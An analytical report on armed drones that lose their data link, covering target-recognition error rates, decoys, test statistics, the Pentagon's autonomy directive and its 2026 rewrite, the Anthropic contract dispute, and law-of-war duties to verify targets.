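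Engineers can recover some of the accuracy that detectors lose in a new region. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used generative AI to produce artificial aerial pictures resembling the new region, and trained detectors on them. Detection improved by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original region alone. The method looks useful for a planned campaign, where an air force can collect pictures of the region beforehand, but it would help less with a vehicle that the enemy keeps hidden until the fighting starts.

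Using a bigger network does not reliably keep a detector accurate in new places. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of software that looks for landmines in pictures from drones and ground robots, found that larger versions of a detector did not consistently keep more of their accuracy. The detectors that did best on familiar ground were not always the best elsewhere.

These results probably somewhat overstate how hard it is to recognize the easiest military targets. Telling 40 similar civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a large missile launcher from a car, and confusing two models of van is harmless. Armed forces also have secret images and may have better software. But *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), which uses a new European collection of military images, calls recognizing military vehicles "a considerable challenge".

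### Holding fire when the score is low

Operators can set a threshold and forbid the aircraft to attack anything whose label scores below it. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best threshold when declining to answer carries a penalty.

For an attack, the calculation is short. Let C be the harm of a wrong attack and V the harm of letting a real target escape. If the object has a chance p of being a target, attacking is worthwhile only when p × V is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

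p > C / (C + V)

If a commander thinks one wrong attack is as bad as 19 missed launchers, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95.

The following invented example has 100 launchers and 900 civilian trucks. The middle columns describe images like the training data, for which the scores are roughly calibrated. The last two columns describe images taken from an unfamiliar angle.

| Lowest score for an attack | Launchers attacked, familiar angle | Trucks attacked, familiar angle | Launchers attacked, new angle | Trucks attacked, new angle |
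|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 10 | 60 | 150 |
| 0.80 | 85 | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 25 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

At the familiar angle, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 means the software misses 25 more launchers and wrongly attacks four fewer trucks. This is worthwhile if a wrong attack counts as 19 missed launchers. By the same measure, raising the threshold again to 0.99 is not worthwhile, because the software misses another 25 launchers and avoids only one more wrong attack.

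From the new angle, the aircraft attacks more trucks than launchers at the same 0.95 threshold. Even at 0.99, it hits three trucks for every two launchers, and by the commander's reckoning it would do better not to attack. The aircraft may be unable to detect this problem from its scores.

Tests on familiar images confirm that declining to answer can work well. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten everyday categories. It got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. With a threshold that let it answer for 84.8 per cent of the images, about 2 per cent of its answers were wrong. By these figures, the threshold prevented around 530 errors but also withheld nearly 1,000 correct answers.

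Withholding a network's low-scoring answers becomes less effective at removing errors as its inputs differ more from its training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found this in tests on artificially damaged photographs and on cancer images from a hospital that had not supplied any training data.

In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network's confidence scores differed from its accuracy by an average of about 1.5 percentage points on digits from familiar sources and about 16 on digits from a new one. Recalibrating the scores may not be enough. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which recalibration brought a detector's scores closer to its accuracy in fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Better-calibrated scores would at least let a cut-off aircraft hold its fire when its confidence was low. But engineers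 generally need labelled images from the new conditions to recalibrate the scores, and an aircraft without a link cannot send them any.

### Decoys

An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose. Armies have long used dummy tanks and mock airbases, and *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) adds that they could now deceive an opponent with synthetic pictures of equipment that doesn't exist. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for the Army's uncrewed systems.

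Raising the confidence threshold for identifying a target does little against a good decoy, because the decoy scores as high as a real launcher. If an enemy sets out nine convincing decoys for each launcher, software that recognises the launcher's appearance perfectly will still be wrong about nine of every ten objects it identifies as launchers. A second kind of sensor may help, since a decoy that looks right may not give off the right heat or radio signals. However, an enemy can imitate some of these too.

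An enemy can also deceive the software itself. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) examines markings designed to mislead aerial detectors, and argues that developers must treat such weaknesses as a security problem as well as an accuracy problem. When a fleet is cut off, nobody can warn the other aircraft about a trick that has fooled one of them, and it will probably fool them too.

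Decoys fool people as well as software. The main advantage of human controllers is access to other information, such as a report that the enemy unloaded ten inflatable launchers the day before. Most attacks on decoys only waste weapons, but an enemy that puts a decoy in a village can draw fire onto the people who live there.

### A tank whose crew is surrendering

All the recognition tests described above measure only the first part of target verification, which is whether the object is the right kind of object. A network that identifies tanks perfectly gives the same label to a tank whose crew is surrendering and to one parked beside a school.

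The sensor often can't detect signs of surrender. The finest detail in the *ATRNet-STAR* radar images is 12 to 15 cm across, so a raised arm is only about one point wide. A good camera at close range might show a white flag or people climbing out with their hands up. Software would need many examples to recognise surrender reliably, but surrenders are rare and vary a great deal. If it learned to spare anyone who waved a white cloth, some soldiers would wave one and keep fighting.

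Software can address small parts of the other two questions, whether an attack is lawful and whether anything has changed. It can prevent attacks on schools and hospitals that are on a preloaded list. It can also track a tank continuously from the time someone approves it as a target until the attack, which at least shows that it is the same tank. But people compile the list before take-off, and tracking a tank doesn't reveal whether a ceasefire has begun.

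Newer models that answer questions about a picture might eventually describe a scene as well as name the objects in it. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explores such a model for radar images. Its images come from the older military set, in which each picture is centred on one vehicle, so there is very little else in them to describe.

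People with a working link can also misjudge a target. During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab, and US investigators considered American forces probably responsible. The Decoder reports that the military had missed a database note identifying the building as a school. Better recognition of buildings would not have prevented this, but some targeting experts hope that software that automatically compares targets with public maps could flag such discrepancies for a person to review. This is a good use for software, and the check can run before takeoff.

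Companies that make armed drones recognise the gap, at least in public. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said an operator makes the final decision to strike, and one said this was to protect civilians.

### What 3,000 trials can prove

Suppose a commander will accept a wrong attack in at most one of every 1,000 encounters with things the aircraft should leave alone. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, testers need enough error-free trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

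(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To show with 95% confidence that a target-recognition system's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. If the system makes one error, they need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

Each trial must present the aircraft with something it should not attack, such as a truck, a bus or a friendly vehicle. Trials with real launchers instead measure how many targets it finds. The trials must also be independent. The Army's thermal cameras recorded 30 frames a second, so filming one truck for 100 seconds would produce 3,000 images, but these would count as little more than one trial.

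Testers need still more trials if they use the same data to choose the threshold, because when they try many thresholds, one may pass by luck. Gogulapati corrects for this across 315 combinations of method, threshold and sample size. With the same correction, testers who tried 20 thresholds would need about 6,000 error-free trials for each one.

The proof only covers conditions like those in the trials. To establish the same rate separately for four viewing angles, five kinds of terrain, and both day and night, testers would need 40 × 3,000, or 120,000 trials. Simulation can supply large numbers of trials cheaply, but Shaya warns that simulated and real radar images still differ. It would be more practical to test a few conditions thoroughly and program the aircraft to attack only in those. That would make the aircraft less useful, and an enemy could still change the conditions by bringing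 in new decoys or vehicles.

Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high over a busy road. If 500 civilian vehicles an hour pass under an aircraft for four hours, its software classifies 2,000 vehicles and, on average, wrongly attacks two of them. The mix of targets and bystanders matters as much as the accuracy of the software, as it did with the Patriot batteries in 2003.

Public trials are far from these numbers, as a field demonstration in Sweden in January 2026 shows. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a small drone that detected vehicles on a snowy test range, ranked them and pursued one without an operator's help. According to Мартищенко, the drone attacked an armoured engineering vehicle while a pilot stood by, and its radio connection worked throughout.

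Scaleout, the Swedish company that made the software, reports that the drone located its targets to within 1 or 2 metres, but gives no rate of recognition errors. The company acknowledges that camouflage and new kinds of target will make the software less accurate. By the formula above, one successful attack is compatible with an error rate as high as 95 per cent. The demonstration is good evidence that a small drone can carry out all the steps, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the drone would choose the wrong vehicle.

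### Comparing software with tired people

Imperfect software can still be an improvement, because people also attack the wrong targets. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews journalist Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to find objects in drone and satellite imagery with AI. One member of the Maven team claimed that "the machine can't be worse than a human." He had witnessed an American attack on friendly forces in 2011 and told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

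The argument has some force, because analysts who watch drone video for hours get tired and miss things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives this as one reason for automating the work. Kraus describes a raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

Direct comparisons of software and people are scarce, and people did better in the best-known one. In tests with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are a few years old, and the software has probably improved since. They also don't measure how well either would have performed after a ten-hour shift, or how often each mistook a harmless object for a target.

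The apparent accuracy of recognition software depends heavily on the measure, as figures from Maven's first months illustrate. Trajectory Magazine reports that after a week of combat trials the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus writes that more than half of its early detections in Somalia were wrong. These figures could both be true of the same software. If it found 80 of the 100 people in a video but also marked 90 bushes as people, 53 per cent of its detections would be wrong.

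A controller may add little by looking at a radar image. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model* says only a well-trained and experienced eye can pick out the subtle differences between such images. The controller contributes mainly through other sources, such as reports of where friendly troops are.

A controller who decides too quickly may not contribute even that. Kraus quotes an officer who rapidly approved Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Software alone may not do much worse than a controller who works like that, and the sensible remedy is to give the controller fewer decisions and more time.

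A fair comparison would give human participants and software the same encounters, including decoys, unfamiliar vehicles and people trying to surrender, and would count wrong attacks separately from missed targets. The human participants should be as tired as real controllers, but they need not be frightened. Controllers of uncrewed aircraft usually sit far from the target, so fear for their own lives causes fewer mistakes among them than among soldiers or missile crews under attack.

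## The Pentagon's lost-link rule and its 2026 rewrite

Onboard software can check only part of what matters about a target, so a military has to decide in advance what an armed drone may attack once it loses contact. The Pentagon wrote a rule for this case in 2012 and dropped the wording in 2023. In June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the whole policy, but no new version was public by early December.

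### One sentence from 2012

The Department of Defense put the rule into the first version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. It required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons would not choose and attack anything that an authorized operator had not already selected.

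The word "degraded" extended the rule to links that only partly work, such as one that still carries orders but no video. A cut-off aircraft was allowed to finish an attack on a target that someone had already selected, such as a bridge that planners had approved before take-off. The rule set no limit on how old that choice could be. The aircraft could not search for a new missile launcher or shoot back at one that had fired on it. The rule did not specify whether it should then go home, circle or keep watching.

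The sentence was part of a list of weapons that could go through the ordinary approval process, not a ban. A developer who wanted an aircraft to choose its own targets after losing its link could still ask three of the Defense Department's most senior officials to approve it. The department's 2017 amendment to the directive changed only titles and references, so the rule stood for just over ten years.

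### What the 2023 version kept

The next version, which took effect on 25 January 2023, does not contain the lost-link sentence. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, describes this version as the first major update since 2012. The table compares the clauses that matter most to a cut-off aircraft.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not attack new targets | No separate rule. A weapon with any autonomous mode generally needs senior approval |
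| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to the limits | End the attack or "seek" operator input | End the attack or "obtain" operator input |
| "Specific target group" | Used without a definition | Defined, with a model of tank or aircraft expressly excluded |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |

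The definitions preserve much of the rule. In the current text, the Department of Defense still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only what an operator has selected, whether or not its link works. An aircraft that obeyed a pilot while connected and chose its own targets when cut off would have both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode. The 2023 text sends weapons with both modes to the senior officials, so the aircraft needs special approval under either version.

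The Pentagon no longer explicitly requires drones to be designed for a lost link. Suppose a drone loses contact and a software fault makes it treat every truck as an approved target. In 2012 that design would have broken a specific rule. Today it counts as a "failure", a term that also covers jamming and degraded communications, and the department must reduce the risk of failures to "acceptable levels". The 2023 glossary adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The department may have thought the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon made the old requirement redundant. But engineers could test a drone against that requirement by cutting its link and seeing what it attacked, while people can disagree about what level of risk is "acceptable".

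Neither version bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper as saying that the "appropriate" level of human judgment can differ even between functions of the same weapon. In practice, according to the agency's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. A commander could therefore send out an approved aircraft that will lose its link and choose its own targets, and still comply with the policy. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that experts saw the new text as permissive, despite its extra pages of ethical principles.

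### Who has to approve an aircraft that hunts alone

Such an aircraft needs approval twice, before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second time.

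In the first review, officials check the design, including whether the weapon can stay within its limits of time and area, whether its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target, and whether lawyers have made a preliminary review. The second review requires results from realistic tests, including tests against an enemy's likely countermeasures. It also requires a way to detect when conditions have changed enough to cause failures, which is difficult if the aircraft cannot report what it sees.

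A change to the software, mission or intended targets requires a new review if it goes substantially beyond what the officials approved. If they approved an uncrewed wingman to attack only on its pilot's order, the Air Force would need a new review before loading software that let it choose and attack targets on its own.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

| Exempt weapons | Could a cut-off strike drone qualify? |
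|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | Yes, if it attacks only what an operator has selected |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or platforms against sudden or massed attacks | No, if it is on its own deep in enemy territory |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Unclear, because nobody can supervise it |
| Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Yes. It could jam a radar, for example |

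The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new in the 2023 version and affects whether a cut-off drone may fire back. It covers only attacks on equipment, and the weapon's design must let an operator step in. A drone that loses contact could keep defending itself if the design only has to allow supervision while the link works, but not if an operator must be able to intervene at the time of the attack. The directive does not settle this, but the stricter reading makes more sense because supervision is meant to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

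Any one of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version did not allow officials to waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception, but a separate clause still requires lawyers to review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. Congress now requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

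The waiver matters because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends a weapon to function. A company could build a drone with software that can choose its own targets, lock that mode, and the department could treat the drone as semi-autonomous. If war broke out and jamming proved worse than expected, a single waiver could open the way to unlocking the mode. Congress might learn of this only after the drones had flown hundreds of missions.

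Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviewers are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons, and DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department still would not discuss its reviews that October. Either nobody had asked to field such a weapon or the department had kept the requests secret. Congress has since required the department to report every year, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

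### Ending an attack when nobody can answer

If a weapon cannot complete an attack within its limits, the 2023 directive requires it to stop or "obtain" more input from its operator. Without a link, it can only stop. The 2012 version said "seek" instead of "obtain", so an aircraft could arguably have sent a request, received no reply and carried on.

An aircraft can enforce a time limit with an onboard clock. A limit on area is harder to enforce if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation. A good inertial navigation system, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements, typically drifts by nearly 2 km an hour. After two hours the aircraft might be 3.7 km from its calculated position. To allow for that error, an aircraft confined to a circle of 10 km radius would have to treat the radius as 6.3 km, which leaves about 40 per cent of the area.

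Other limits depend on changes that the aircraft's sensors may not show, such as a ceasefire. The practical answer is to make the permission expire. Suppose that something which should cancel the attack happens on average once every 20 hours. The chance that it has happened by time t, in hours, is

P = 1 − e^(−t/20)

The chance is 0.8 per cent after ten minutes and 18 per cent after four hours. A commander who can accept a 1 per cent chance should let the permission lapse after about 12 minutes.

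A weak one-way link could keep renewing the aircraft's permission to attack. A coded message of 1,000 bits takes a tenth of a second to send at 10 kilobits per second, and the aircraft does not have to reply. If the messages stop, the permission ends when the last renewal runs out. But this means an enemy who can jam the link for 12 minutes can take away that permission.

Expiring permission would also help meet the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates. They call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Operators cannot do this by radio once an aircraft is cut off, but they can set it beforehand to shut itself off.

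The directive is less clear about what the aircraft has to stop, because its glossary does not define "engagement". If the word means an attack on one vehicle, the aircraft could break off that attack and move on to the next vehicle, but if it means the whole series of attacks, the aircraft must stop attacking altogether. The second meaning fits the purpose better, since a limit on time or area would achieve little if it restarted with each new attack.

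### Ten tanks that have scattered

The definition of a "specific target group" matters most when targets move after a commander approves an attack. In the example from Just Security, a brigade sends drones against a formation of tanks, which scatters in the 20 minutes between the sighting and the drones' arrival. Suppose the formation had ten tanks and the drones have lost their links.

A formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. The commander approved these ten tanks, but the drones' software can probably recognise only their model.

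The more natural reading is that the approval still covers the same ten tanks wherever they go, provided that the drones can tell them from any others. One could argue that the group stopped existing when the tanks drove apart, but the definition requires only a "discrete group of potential targets", not that they stay together. It would also be odd if tank crews could cancel an attack by taking different roads.

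At 30 km/h, the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square km. If a drone is equally likely to find any tank of that model in the area, the chance that it has found one of the ten is

P = N / (N + ρA)

where N is the number of approved tanks, ρ is the number of other tanks of the same model per square km, and A is the area. With one other tank per 300 square km, the chance is about 90 per cent. With one per 20 square km, as there might be near a front line, it is 39 per cent. To keep it at 90 per cent there, the drones would have to arrive within about five minutes of the sighting.

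The directive already allows some uncertainty of this kind for homing missiles that lock on after launch. Their crews need only "maximize the probability" that the seeker detects the right targets, and the directive sets no minimum probability. If 39 per cent is the best that any tactic can achieve, a commander could argue that the drones still qualify, even though nobody selected most of the tanks they might attack, which would make the distinction between a group and a model almost meaningless.

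The classification is also a poor guide to the danger. If a drone attacks the wrong tank and it also belongs to the enemy, few commanders would regret it. Attacking one of the original ten may do much more harm if that tank has taken cover between houses that nobody checked. But if the other tanks are friendly, attacking the wrong one is worse.

If a reconnaissance aircraft had tracked each tank continuously and sent the tank's new position before the link failed, the drones could attack as semi-autonomous weapons. Otherwise they should break off unless they arrive very soon after the sighting or the commander knows that no other tanks are nearby. A commander who wants them to search the whole area needs an autonomous weapon that has passed the senior review.

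### Anthropic's argument from reliability

In early 2026 a contract dispute brought the Pentagon's policy to wide attention. In July 2025 the department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). In a strategy memo of the same date, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

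Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and said they might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that current frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic went to court on 9 March. A district court blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay, a decision that the Congressional Research Service describes as undoing the first ruling.

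The dispute was about what the department might do later, since it was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Claude also differs greatly from the small recognition networks that run on drones, so the failures of those networks at new angles and in new places support Amodei's caution about autonomous weapons in general but are not direct evidence about Claude. His argument would also weaken as models improved.

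The government also had a reasonable concern. Armed forces that depend on a model need to know that its maker will not withdraw it during a war, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide which lawful weapons a country uses. But whether a product is reliable enough for a task is a factual question, and its maker may know more about its faults than anyone else. The directive requires realistic testing before an autonomous weapon enters service, so the senior officials ought to weigh a maker's warning as evidence.

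### Ninety days for a new directive

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. Trump complained in it of "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and called for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He also ordered agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that troops depend on.

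The memorandum does not mention lost links, but it requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Nobody can do either with an aircraft that is out of contact, so a strict reading would support restoring the 2012 rule. But given the call for speed, the memorandum might require only that operators can control the aircraft while the link works.

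Outside experts disagreed about how much to change. Just Security argued that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. CSIS wanted to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the command software that selects targets and assigns drones to them. This matters for lost links because such software could pick a target before launch and pass it to a drone that then flies without radio contact. The existing text partly addresses this problem because it defines an operator as a person, so a target chosen only by software would not count as one selected by an operator.

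CSIS also called the link to an operator the one critical weakness of today's drones, and wanted American forces to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises. Exercises would be a good place to find out what an aircraft does when it loses that link, because it can choose the wrong target there without killing anyone.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about another revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to put into law the human role in decisions about force.

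### Questions from Congress, and a draft law

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June with six questions about the update and requested answers by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons on their territory.

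Gallego's most original concern was that an enemy might cause such incidents on purpose. If a decoy tricked an American drone into hitting an ally's village, the ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the following week, and none has become public since.

Two days before Gallego's letter, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang reports that the bill would turn the directive's review process into law. It would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. The weapons would also have to send their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets.

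A drone that searches for and attacks targets while cut off cannot provide supervision, manual control or monitoring data. The bill would nearly ban such drones if it requires these features throughout an attack, but they could comply if it requires them only while the drone is connected. Liang's account does not make clear which was meant. Adding a version of the 2012 sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

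The draft's requirement for records is easier to meet without a link, because a drone can store its data until it returns, although one that explodes on its target would destroy them. The committee also wanted a central collection of reports on failures and near misses, which could help engineers find a fault before it affects a whole fleet. However, the department's operational testing office, which would check that the weapons worked as expected, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

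The House committee's shorter version told the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left it more discretion. Liang thought the Senate text's passage was uncertain. Congress was still considering additions to the annual defence bill on 3 December, according to a Washington Sun report on chip exports, so the committee's rules had not become law by then.

### No new directive in public

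Three months after the 3 September deadline, no updated Directive 3000.09 had appeared in public. The Pentagon may have completed one without releasing it, though it published both earlier versions. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, so they might learn of a new text before the public does. The 2023 version remains the latest public statement of the policy.

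Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander and 1 October 2027 for beginning operations. The officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The milestones Vincent lists do not include a new directive.

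## The legal duty to verify a target, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but American commanders also have to obey the law of war. The main rules for an attack that nobody can check as it happens are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to wars between states. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined. These four states are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice because they accept them as law.

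### Five rules for an attack

| Rule | What the attacker must do | Does it bind the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects | Yes, as custom |
| Doubt | Presume that a person, or an object normally in civilian use, is civilian if there is doubt | Disputed |
| Verification | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Yes, as custom |
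| Proportionality | Hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Yes, as custom |
| Cancellation | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other rules | Yes, in a slightly weaker form |

An object can be a military objective by its nature, like a tank, or because of how the enemy uses it, like a bus full of soldiers. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

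The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) listed four of these rules as customary law in a 2005 study, though the US government objected to the study's methods. The study has no separate rule presuming civilian status when there is doubt, and states disagree most about this presumption. Until July 2023, the Pentagon denied in its law-of-war manual that customary law included this presumption. In the current edition, it tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The Protocol requires attackers to call off an unlawful attack, while the ICRC's version of the customary rule requires them to do everything feasible to call it off.

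Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, breaks the duty to verify into four steps. An attacker must gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the law permits an attack on such an object, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari stresses that the duty concerns the particular object. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still check whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

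"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones such as the risk that gathering more information would pose to one's own troops. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected as unrealistic a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly. They adopted a duty of effort instead, so a commander can fulfil it and still hit the wrong target.

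### A convoy that changes on the way

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft finds six army trucks and four civilian buses driving together. Analysts have watched enemy soldiers board the buses. A commander approves an attack on all ten vehicles and sends an uncrewed aircraft, expecting it to lose its data link on the way. By the time it arrives 45 minutes later, the soldiers have got off the buses and families fleeing the area have taken their place. The ten vehicles are still together on the only road. The software checks their number, models and order, finds that they match, and attacks.

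All ten vehicles were lawful targets at launch, but the buses were civilian again by the time of the attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses a very similar example, in which a bus temporarily carries troops and returns to purely civilian use before a weapon strikes it.

On a lenient reading of "feasible", the commander may have done nothing wrong. Nobody could look at the convoy again once the link had failed, and the law doesn't require the impossible. The commander therefore met the duty by planning with fresh information and giving the aircraft the best onboard checks available. The Protocol's history supports this reading, since its drafters deliberately required only effort. The reading also fits long-accepted weapons. A gun crew cannot recall a shell, and some cruise missiles fly for more than an hour to targets that planners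 checked beforehand.

On a strict reading, the commander broke the law by sending the aircraft to attack. The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and this commander knew before take-off that nobody would be able to check the buses again. The commander could have waited, used a weapon with a working link, left out the buses, or sent the aircraft only to watch. On this reading, the impossibility of checking is no excuse, because the commander chose the plan that caused it.

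Sari's evidence mostly favours the strict reading. Under a 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol, attackers may not strike if they have no information showing that a military target exists or where it is. The British military manual requires staff to keep reviewing target lists, and gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a lawful target when the unit moves. Danish and Norwegian manuals say that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty to verify it. Sari concludes that this duty continues until the engagement begins, so nobody can fulfil it merely by switching on a weapon that will find its own target.

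But the strict reading would go too far if it required a live check of the target before every impact, because that would rule out most long-range missiles. It is more convincing as a rule about what a commander may assume from an earlier check. A bridge checked at noon will almost certainly be unchanged at 12:45, but a bus may have new passengers by then. Sari notes that a 2021 SIPRI study left open how long an advance check stays valid. That has to depend on the target and on how quickly its surroundings change.

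Another weakness of the lenient reading is that the word "feasible" limits only how much checking the law demands, not the rule on doubt. If a commander has made every feasible check and still doesn't know who is on the buses, the Protocol requires the commander to presume that the passengers are civilians.

### How much doubt is too much?

Suppose that requisitioned buses return to civilian use after two hours on average, at random. The chance that these have done so t hours after the last check is

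P = 1 − e^(−t/2)

After 45 minutes the chance is about 31 per cent. Whether that is enough doubt to prevent an attack depends on whose standard the commander applies:

- Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. The buses would pass at 45 minutes, but fail after about 83.
- France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". If that means 95 per cent, the check on the buses would expire after about six minutes.
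- Britain gives the benefit of the doubt to a possible civilian only if the doubt is "substantial". A chance of nearly one in three arguably is.
- The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief, and rules out attacks based on "mere speculation".

An ICRC commentary sets a much higher standard, under which even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information. Many military lawyers reject that as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, and that the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would do. That seems right, but it makes the duty harder to program. A commander could accept more doubt about a lone missile launcher in a desert than about four full buses, and would have to program that judgement into the aircraft before takeoff.

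The army trucks are easier to classify. They are military by nature, and a few new passengers don't make them civilian objects. But an attack on them could now kill people in the nearby buses. If each bus carries 40 passengers, the convoy contains 160 civilians, and the staff had counted none. The commander's assessment of harm against advantage is therefore badly out of date, and software that detects only vehicles cannot redo it.

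This is a general problem for weapons that find their own targets. Sari points out that attackers have to verify the target before they can judge proportionality, so a person cannot finish the judgement at launch if the machine will choose the target later. The commander could replace that judgement with a crude rule, such as attacking a truck only if no other vehicle is within 200 metres. Software can measure distance, and if the vehicles were close together, the rule would have protected the families but also let the trucks escape.

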